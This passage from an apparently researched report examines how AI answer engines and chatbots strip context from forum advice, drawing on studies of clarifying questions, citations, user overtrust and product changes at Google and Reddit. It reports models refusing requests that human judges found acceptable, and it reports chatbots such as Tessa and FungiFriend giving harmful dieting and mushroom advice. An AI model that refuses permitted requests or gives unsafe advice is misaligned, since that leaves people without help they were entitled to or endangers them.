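Zhang and colleagues argue that developers mostly train models on single exchanges and reward direct answers, which discourages questions. Zhang's team instead rewarded a model for questions that obtained useful information, and it asked for missing information in more than 88% of vague requests without bothering users whose requests were complete. Models' tendency not to ask therefore comes mostly from training, and developers can change it.

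Guessing also works fairly often, so a developer who sees only how a model performs with limited information might be satisfied and overlook the lost accuracy. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reports results on three sets of medical test questions for a model that had to answer without asking anything. It chose the right option for 58% to 69% of the questions with limited information about the patient, and for 86% to 91% with full information.

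HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a standard test for health questions. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations and criteria written by doctors for marking the replies. Some of the conversations omit details that a good reply should ask about. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues entered 3,611 HealthBench questions into Google in September 2026 and got an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 32.3% for context awareness, which includes seeking missing details. The criteria were written for chatbots, so they are probably somewhat too strict for overviews, which are short replies to searches.

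Omissions also accounted for 89% of the points the overviews lost for accuracy, and false or harmful statements for 11%. In 2,065 cases, the doctors had named specific wrong or dangerous claims that a reply should avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one of them. The overviews did much better with emergencies, sending people to urgent care when appropriate in 94.9% of 413 cases.

ChatGPT may be better at asking for context. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that doctors reviewed 3,500 replies to health conversations, some written by models and some by other doctors, who had unlimited time and could use the internet but not AI. The reviewers found that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model offered to free users, failed to seek needed context less often than either older models or the doctors did. This is progress for a product that, by OpenAI's count, more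 than 230 million people a week use for health questions. But doctors don't usually advise strangers by message. In a consultation, they routinely ask questions and can see the patient.

### Whether asking helps

A model can also ask too many questions or the wrong ones. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models 50 artificial patient cases, each at four levels of completeness. The models could name a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a doctor. They were not told how much information was hidden. In 137 of the 200 situations, the three models did not all choose the same option.

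Qwen 3.8 27B asked for another fact in 80% of situations when it had a quarter of the information, and in half of them when it had all of it, so much of its asking did not depend on whether it needed more information. Gemini 3.7 Flash, by contrast, named a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three quarters of the information. Compared with a fact picked at random, the fact Qwen asked for seemed to make it more likely to name a diagnosis, though the evidence was borderline, and it did not reliably make the diagnosis correct.

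Asking the user questions helps much more when a separate program, rather than the model, chooses them. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between the user and the chatbot. It uses a map of medical knowledge to list the answers that fit the question so far, then asks for the fact that would best distinguish between them. On 1,034 questions about symptoms, five chatbots named the exact diagnosis first in 57.7% to 71.1% of cases with the program's help, and in at most 11.0% without it.

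Much of that gain is due to the design of the test. The researchers had deliberately hidden the facts that would settle the diagnosis, and three common infections made up two thirds of the cases. Always guessing viral sinusitis would have scored 29%, far better than the unaided chatbots did.

Their other test is closer to everyday advice. It asked whether a food was safe for a person whose medical condition the question did not mention. Of the 487 foods, 186 were unsafe for that person:

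| Model | Unsafe foods approved: answering directly | Unsafe foods approved: after questions | Safe foods forbidden: answering directly | Safe foods forbidden: after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 | 6 | 16.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 14 | 11.6% | 12.6% |
| Mistral Large | 9 | 9 | 21.3% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 8 | 23.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 26 | 15.3% | 7.0% |

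Once it knew the person's condition, Claude forbade far fewer safe foods and approved far fewer unsafe ones. Gemini became less strict, so it forbade fewer safe foods but approved five times as many unsafe ones. Accuracy still rose for all five models, including Gemini, so accuracy can be misleading when one kind of error is much worse than the other. The earlier question about sharpening knives involved the same trade-off between protecting novices and turning away people who would have been fine.

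### Advice in private: the Nelson case

A chatbot that talks to someone for months may learn far more about them than a forum would. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student from California, died of an overdose in May 2025. His family sued OpenAI in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT at first declined to discuss taking drugs but later gave him personal advice about it. Chat excerpts chosen for a lawsuit or a news story can leave out warnings that appeared elsewhere in the conversations. When the news site SFGate first reported the death in January 2026, OpenAI called it heartbreaking and said its models are designed to respond to sensitive questions with care and to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely.

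Nobody has shown that the advice came from a forum, so the case can't count as an example of a post that lost its context. It matters here because the alleged advice resembles the harm reduction found on drug forums, but without the other members. On the steroid forum, two people objected when someone recommended a new drug to a near-beginner. Nobody else reads a private chat, so if the chatbot misjudges a user's tolerance or state of mind, only the user can object, and they asked because they didn't know the answer.

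Forums fail their members too, and nobody can say whether one would have saved this man.

A long chat history doesn't guarantee safer answers. The models in U-SafeBench had a one-line description of the user directly beside the request and mostly ignored it. In a chat that has lasted several months, the most important remark may be thousands of messages back. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A forum regular may also forget what a poster said months ago, but newcomers to the thread can scroll up and read it.

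### Tessa: ordinary advice for the wrong readers

Most of the examples so far concern specialised advice that reaches the general public. The reverse happened in 2023 at the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity that was closing its staffed helpline and offered a chatbot called Tessa on its website. Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried Tessa and reported that it recommended cutting calories and weighing oneself regularly. The charity took it offline within days.

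Doctors give advice like Tessa's to many patients who need to lose weight, but for someone recovering from anorexia, it can encourage the behaviour that makes the illness dangerous. Nobody traced Tessa's tips to a forum or any other particular text, and they are common enough to have come from almost anywhere.

Tessa could have avoided this without asking a clarifying question. Anyone who opened a chat on that website had an obvious reason to be worried about eating disorders, so its operators knew the most important fact about its users before the chat began. NPR reported at the time that researchers had originally designed Tessa to give prewritten replies, and that the company running it had later added generative AI. The original replies were written for this audience, much as a forum's pinned guide is written for its members, but there was no guarantee that AI-generated replies would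 suit it.

### Links that few readers open

Readers could recover some of the missing context by opening an answer's links, but few do. In a July 2025 Pew Research Center report, Athena Chapekis and Anna Lieb analyzed how 900 American adults had used Google that March. When a results page included an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a link inside the summary in 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

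Google objected that the method was flawed and that the searches did not represent its traffic. The comparison does have a weakness, because Google shows summaries mainly for questions, and someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may have no reason to click on anything even without a summary. We therefore can't attribute the whole difference between 8% and 15% to the summaries. The 1% figure doesn't depend on that comparison, although Google may have changed how it displays links in the almost two years since then.

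Some of the people who did not click presumably needed nothing more, and others may have ignored the answer because they doubted it. Pew recorded clicks, so it can't tell these groups apart. But very few of them could have checked what a source said.

Links can also affect readers who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Yifan Ding and colleagues found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers included citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

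That extra trust has little basis for Google's health answers. Agnoli and colleagues used a classifier to compare 12,175 statements with the pages attached to them and, after correcting for its errors, estimated that the pages supported 56.7% of the statements. In one overview, Google told a parent whose child had bumped their head to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised. The 56.7% figure is much lower than the one from the audit of trending searches described earlier, but that audit accepted support from any page the overview cited, and its questions were simpler.

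How well an overview was supported was also practically unrelated to the marks the doctors gave it for accuracy and completeness. Overviews that cited nothing scored 40.4%, against 39.2% for those with citations. The researchers suggest that the system may write mostly from what the model learned in training, or may look for citations after composing the answer. If so, a reader who sees a reputable hospital cited next to a sentence about their symptoms can't assume that the sentence came from the hospital's page.

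A lack of links isn't a useful warning sign either. Overviews cited no source for 17.6% of the high-risk questions, where checking matters most, and 6.4% of the low-risk ones. Long questions explain much of this difference. Among short questions, the figures were 7.5% and 4.3%.

### One confident voice

Readers who don't check an answer have to judge it by how it sounds. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shruthi Shekar and colleagues showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some written by doctors on an online health service and the rest by a language model, GPT-3. Participants could not reliably tell which were which. They rated GPT-3's inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and were inclined to follow the inaccurate advice. GPT-3 was often wrong by today's standards, so the experiment is little guide to how often current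 answers are wrong, but people have no obvious new way of spotting the ones that are.

Asking a model the same question again doesn't work very well as a check on its answer. In the painkiller test, Kousar and colleagues put every question to each model five times. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its most common answer 93.6% of the time, on average, but that answer was correct for only 54.8% of the questions. A reader who got a wrong answer and asked again would usually get the same one. The models' confidence ratings were not much help either, because they were nearly as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

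The best evidence about what people do with medical answers comes from a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026). Participants read descriptions of everyday medical situations, then judged what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The others used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

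Given the full descriptions directly, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The group without a chatbot did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of care. Across all groups, only about 43% of these choices were right, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

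Part of the loss occurred because participants left things out. The researchers read 30 of the conversations in full and found that the first message was incomplete in 16. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. The participants had a written description in front of them and only had to copy it. Someone who is actually ill has no such text and may not know that a stiff neck is worth mentioning.

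Many participants were given a right answer but failed to pick it out. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, about twice as often as the participants' final answers did. The models typically offered about two possibilities, of which only 34.0% were correct, and the conditions people chose were hardly better, at 38.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall from 94.9% to 34.5% to incomplete descriptions of symptoms, but most of it came from people who had already been given a right answer, and better questions from the chatbot would not have solved that part of the problem.

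Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. Two participants, who could not see each other's conversations, described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers collected their data in the autumn of 2024, and current models are far better at medicine and, by OpenAI's account, at asking questions. It is unknown whether this has closed the gap for ordinary users, because a better model does not ensure that people describe their symptoms fully or recognise the right suggestion. The researchers also tried replacing the participants with AI models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios. This matters for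 the research on clarifying questions, because Zhang and colleagues used a simulated user that reveals a hidden fact whenever the model asks the right question, and Yang and Wu took the answers straight from the case record. Real patients forget, misunderstand the question or leave out something embarrassing.

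## Changes to products and community controls, and their costs

A company that doesn't want its answer engine to repeat a community's advice to outsiders can leave forum posts out, decline to answer, show more of where the advice came from, or let the community decide. Google and Reddit have tried versions of all four since 2024, but there is little public data on how much harm any of them prevented.

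### Leaving forums out and withholding answers

After the glue answer spread in May 2024, Google announced more than a dozen technical changes to AI Overviews. It limited satire and humour, and limited the use of posts by ordinary users in answers "that could offer misleading advice". It also got better at detecting nonsensical questions, stopped showing overviews for some searches where they had not helped, and tightened the conditions for showing them in health searches.

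The limit on users' posts might well have blocked the original comment about glue, but it could not have blocked the June answer, which came from a news article. If Google applied the limit strictly to plumbing, it would also remove the tap post, which is good advice for plumbers, and any reply correcting that post. Google did not say which subjects the limit covers or how many answers the limit changed.

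In January 2026 Google removed the overviews for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests", according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). The Guardian had found overviews that gave normal ranges for liver tests without saying that the ranges depend on age, sex and ethnicity. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reported that slightly reworded searches could still bring up an overview. None of these reports traces the ranges to a forum.

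Removing an answer for one exact phrase achieves little, because worried people word their searches differently. Google evidently did not stop showing overviews for health questions in general, since eight months later Agnoli and colleagues got one for nearly all of theirs.

Users lose less when a search engine withholds an AI overview than when a chatbot declines to answer, because the search page still shows the ordinary links, including any forum threads with their replies. The chatbot user may have nothing else on the screen.

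Google also kept adding features that use forum posts. In March 2025 it launched "What People Suggest", which used AI to sort health discussions from Reddit, Quora and X into themes. Google's *6 health AI updates we shared at The Check Up* argued that people want reliable information from experts but "also value hearing from others who have similar experiences". Its example was a person with arthritis who wanted to know how others with the condition exercise. Google had dropped the feature by March 2026 and, according to TechSpot, said the decision had nothing to do with safety or quality. Two months later, Google announced that its AI answers would show previews of forum posts.

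It is harder to establish whether overviews now cite forums more often than they did just after the glue answer, because the audit by Xu and colleagues covers only about six weeks of 2026 and can't show a trend. The previews do suggest that Google has become more willing to show readers forum posts.

### What people lose when a system refuses

Some people will take a drug or try a risky sport whatever an answer engine tells them. The argument for harm reduction is that refusing to answer only leaves these people less informed. Excluding forums can leave them even less informed, because forums sometimes have the information first, as they did for most of the new drugs that Soussan and Kjellgren studied. A system restricted to official sources would have had little information for the earliest users of those drugs.

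The evidence that refusals harm people who use drugs is mostly indirect. CASE-Bench found that models refused requests that most human judges considered acceptable in context, but it did not follow anyone who had been refused. Presumably some people who are refused get better advice from a forum, while others guess.

The strength of the argument depends on who is asking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask about a risky activity, and good advice lowers the chance of injury from 5% to 2% for those who go ahead. On a specialist forum, 900 of them will go ahead anyway and the rest are just curious. Among the public, only 100 will go ahead anyway.

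| Injuries per 1,000 people who ask | Forum | Public |
|---|---|---|
| The system refuses | 45 | 5 |
| It answers, and none of the curious try the activity | 18 | 2 |
| It answers, and a third of the curious try it | 19 | 8 |

On the forum, answering prevents injuries even if it persuades every curious reader to try the activity. Among the public, it causes more injuries than it prevents once it persuades more than one in six curious readers. So a moderator who defends frank advice and a company that withholds the same advice could both be right. The table also shows that a company would need to find out how many people take up an activity because an answer made it sound manageable. The company could not learn this from chat logs alone, since people seldom report back.

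A system can also decline part of a question and refer the person to someone who can answer it. In November 2026, a group of British health charities wrote to the UK's minister for AI to ask for safety standards. Liver UK (2026), one of the signatories, wants AI health information to be based on trusted UK sources, to mention support services, and to be monitored for its effect on patient safety. Requiring trusted UK sources would exclude most forum posts. Mentioning support services could restore some of what patients get from each other, because these services often connect people with the same disease, who can then ask each other questions.

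### Showing who is speaking

In May 2026, Google announced in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* that AI answers can include previews of posts from public discussions and social media, with the creator's name, handle or community name beside the link. Readers can therefore see that a sentence comes from a person on a particular forum and is not Google's own advice.

The heading above the quotes could undo this. Engadget's *Google's AI search results will now turn to Reddit for expert advice* noted that Google's sample picture showed quotes from Reddit, forums and blogs under the title "Expert Advice". According to MacRumors' *Google Search AI Mode Gets 'Expert Advice' From Reddit and Social Media* (2026), Google told reporters that the title varies with the question and can also be "Community Perspectives". "Expert Advice" may suit a plumber's post on a plumbing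 forum, but Google would have to know that the writer is a plumber. If it doesn't, the label could cause the same confusion that worried the health worker on r/FamilyMedicine.

How much an accurate label helps depends on how much it shows. The owner of the Christmas cactus might see any of these:

| What the answer shows | What the owner could work out |
|---|---|
| "Don't water it until March" | Nothing that limits the advice |
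| The same, marked as one person's experience | It may not hold for other plants |
| The name of a desert cactus forum | It may not hold for a plant from a forest |
| The whole reply, quoted | The writer was describing one plant and is away every February |
| The whole thread | The plant in the photograph looks different, and somebody may have objected |

The third row helps only owners who know that a Christmas cactus comes from a forest, and they probably didn't need to ask. No row would help with the tap post, since neither the forum's name nor the thread mentions the stopcock. Even a word-for-word quotation can leave out the circumstances of a remark, as happened when Reddit Answers quoted the one about heroin. Quoting more of a post also exposes more about the person who wrote it.

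In practice, readers see less than the table allows for. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) describes documentation that Google published in November. Sources can appear as small link icons in the text, as grouped cards, or as an expandable row of cards, with the site's name, its icon and the page title. For the knife thread, readers would see "First time with a stone" and the website's name, which might not mention Japanese knives. Google says it weighs relevance and quality against a clear layout and a variety of sources when choosing which links to show.

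Google keeps changing this layout, and sometimes the change shows readers less. In September 2026 it tested moving the cards on desktop computers from the side of the answer to the bottom. Screenshots in *Google AI Overviews Testing Citations Cards At Bottom Again* (Schwartz, 2026) show that readers in the test saw only the icons in the text until they expanded the answer. In October some cards began to carry descriptions written by AI (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Overview Citation Cards With AI Summary Descriptions*), so a reader who uses such a card to check the answer is reading a second summary. If the description drops the word "mine" from the cactus reply, the card will seem to confirm the general instruction in the answer.

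In another October update, by contrast, Google added more links, placed some of them higher up and made their design more prominent. Outsiders cannot tell whether people now use these links, because Google does not release the number of clicks and Pew's figures on clicks cover an older design. When Schwartz asked for the number, Google replied that it would "introduce additional metrics over time" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again*).

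Click counts also wouldn't show whether a label informs people who never open the link, which is its main purpose. To measure that, researchers could show one group the cactus advice with the forum's name and another group the same advice without it, then ask both whether they would stop watering a Christmas cactus. Ding and colleagues found that even random citations increased trust, which is a reason to run such a test before relying on labels. A community's name might make some readers more careful, but it might make others more confident because a specialist forum sounds knowledgeable.

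### Keeping the replies with the post

A label shows readers where a post came from, but not that the thirtieth post in the thread contradicts the second. To catch the contradiction, the system has to read the whole thread. Google's documentation suggests that AI Overviews normally use less than that. The system checks that the ranked results are relevant and then gives the model snippets from those pages, and the model may run further searches on parts of the question. The owner of the soft German knife gets the warning only if a snippet includes it.

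Current models could often read whole threads easily. The steroid threads that Tighe and colleagues read had about 13 posts each, and the Italian Facebook threads had about 11 statements. But the popular threads that Soussan and Kjellgren chose averaged 218 posts, so a system that read several of them for every question would process a lot of text irrelevant to the asker. It could read less by taking only the best-matching post, the question it answered and any replies to it. That would have kept "It's his second course. Read the post" next to the advice it corrected, though this method fails on forums where members don't mark which post they are answering.

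How much whole threads help depends on how often someone corrected the error. They would have supplied a correction for most of the errors on the breast cancer list, but in only about a quarter of the affected threads in the Facebook groups. Even on the breast cancer list, corrections usually took hours, so an answer engine that copied a message soon after it appeared would have to check the thread again later to find them.

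A model that receives a correction may also fail to use it, especially if models' tendency to favor repeated claims extends to bad advice that members quote in order to attack it. Fetching whole threads is practical, since the fact-checking system on X already does it. Testing whether it makes advice safer would require giving the same model the same questions with single posts and with whole threads, then comparing how often its advice was unsafe. None of the studies described in this report did this.

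Even a complete thread leaves out what members read before they joined in, such as the pinned guides on the steroid forums. To treat its users as the forum treats newcomers, a system would need to fetch those guides too and show the relevant part before the two-line answer.

### What moderators can switch off

Moderators know better than a search company which of their community's posts assume an experienced reader, but they have little power to act on that knowledge. The moderators of r/FamilyMedicine could not turn off Reddit Answers even on their own pages. Moderators can still delete posts and ban topics, as those of r/biohackers did with peptides and hormone replacement. Such bans protect both members and outsiders from planted posts, but they also end honest discussion of those topics.

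Reddit said that its answer engine excludes private communities, so making a forum private is probably the most reliable way for moderators to keep its posts out of the answers. When thousands of Reddit forums went private in June 2023 to protest new charges for access to the site's data, people who followed search results to them could not read the posts. Reddit made going private harder in 2024, when it began requiring moderators of established public forums to get its approval first.

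People who run a forum on their own website have more choice. They can use a file on the site to list pages that automated visitors should not access, although a company can ignore it. They can also ask Google not to index their pages. AI Overviews draw on the same index as ordinary search, so this removes the forum from both, and newcomers can no longer find the pinned guide through Google. Blocking also doesn't remove advice that a model has already learned in training.

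Some platforms have put the AI system inside the community instead. In November 2024, 404 Media reported that a chatbot called FungiFriend had joined a Facebook group for identifying mushrooms in the north-eastern United States. When Rick Claypool, a researcher at the consumer group Public Citizen, asked it about cooking a species that can accumulate arsenic, the bot called the mushroom edible and suggested ways to prepare it. A moderator told 404 Media that Meta, which owns Facebook, had added the bot automatically and that the group would remove it.

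Nobody traced the bot's answer to a post, so the bot may have invented it or repeated an error from an old cookery text. Either way, the bot had the context that advice loses when it leaves a community. It was in the right group, among people who could have corrected it, and its name even mentioned fungi. But it didn't show the caution that experienced foragers show when a beginner asks about eating something. Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests why. Giving a model a community's name and description barely improved its predictions of how members would react to a particular article. A developer could write the group's rules into the bot's instructions, but the moderators would have to supply them, and in this case they had not asked for a bot.

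The group had an advantage over someone using a chatbot alone, because Claypool and the moderators could see what the bot was saying and warn others. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that normally, harm from AI health advice leaves no record outside the company's own platform, users have no way to report it, and independent researchers cannot measure it. Moderators who can remove a bot from their group also have a control that Reddit's moderators did not have over Reddit Answers.

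### Closing the site to outsiders

Reddit has begun to restrict who can read and copy its posts. According to MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026), it planned to retire its RSS feeds, which let other programs follow new posts, in November 2026 and to shut its old public data interface in March 2027, while keeping its existing agreements. At the end of October it announced that it would become mainly a site for people who log in. *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Steve Huffman, gave three reasons: a better experience for users, a stronger advertising business and protection against bots that copy its data.

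Reddit will test the change outside the United States first and has not settled what visitors without an account will be able to read, beyond the homepage and any post they reach through a search engine or a shared link. As long as those links stay open, someone without an account who gets a forum tip from an answer engine can still read the thread and look for objections. If Reddit closed them, companies that pay for its posts could keep summarising threads that those readers could not check.

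Reddit's licences could require buyers to show the community's name, pass on the replies or leave out certain forums. Huffman told Axios that the way other platforms use and display Reddit's data can affect Reddit itself, so the company has a reason to ask for such conditions. It also has a reason not to ask for too much, because revenue outside advertising, which includes licensing, came to $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 35% in a year. The members who wrote the posts don't negotiate these agreements, so a plumber can't make mentioning the stopcock a condition of using their advice.

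In July 2026 Huffman criticised AI summaries in a letter to investors, writing, "People don’t want a summary of Reddit; they want Reddit" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Reddit CEO Pushes Back Against AI-Powered Search Results*, 2026). He contrasted summaries with Reddit's deep discussions and passionate debates, which are where members correct each other. But Reddit Answers also summarises Reddit, and its failures in 2025 included losing this kind of context. Huffman's main public complaint about Google was that AI Overviews had not brought websites as much value as the old list of links, and The Wall Street Journal had reported that Reddit was considering ending its $60 million licence with Google.

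Google disputes that the summaries have taken so many visits from websites. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said in November that "people don't want purely AI, they want AI and the web" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI*), which is close to Huffman's view of what readers want. She thinks a page that only gives the time in Japan has lost its purpose, but that people who care about fashion still want other people's opinions. She said the people who turn to AI for fashion are those with little interest in it, who just don't want to look stupid.

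Readers of advice about taps and knives split in much the same way, but here the split is a problem. Enthusiasts read the whole thread, while people who just want the job done read only the summary, even though they need the rest of the thread most.

Closing the site also affects people who read but never post. They learn from other people's questions, and some have good reasons not to open an account on a forum about drugs or a stigmatised illness. Reddit says members won't have to give their real names, and its app is getting back a private browsing mode, but readers will still need an account. Outside researchers may lose access too. Xu and colleagues already had to leave Reddit out of their accuracy check, and unless Reddit makes an exception for researchers, the next auditors will find it even harder to compare an answer with the thread it came from.
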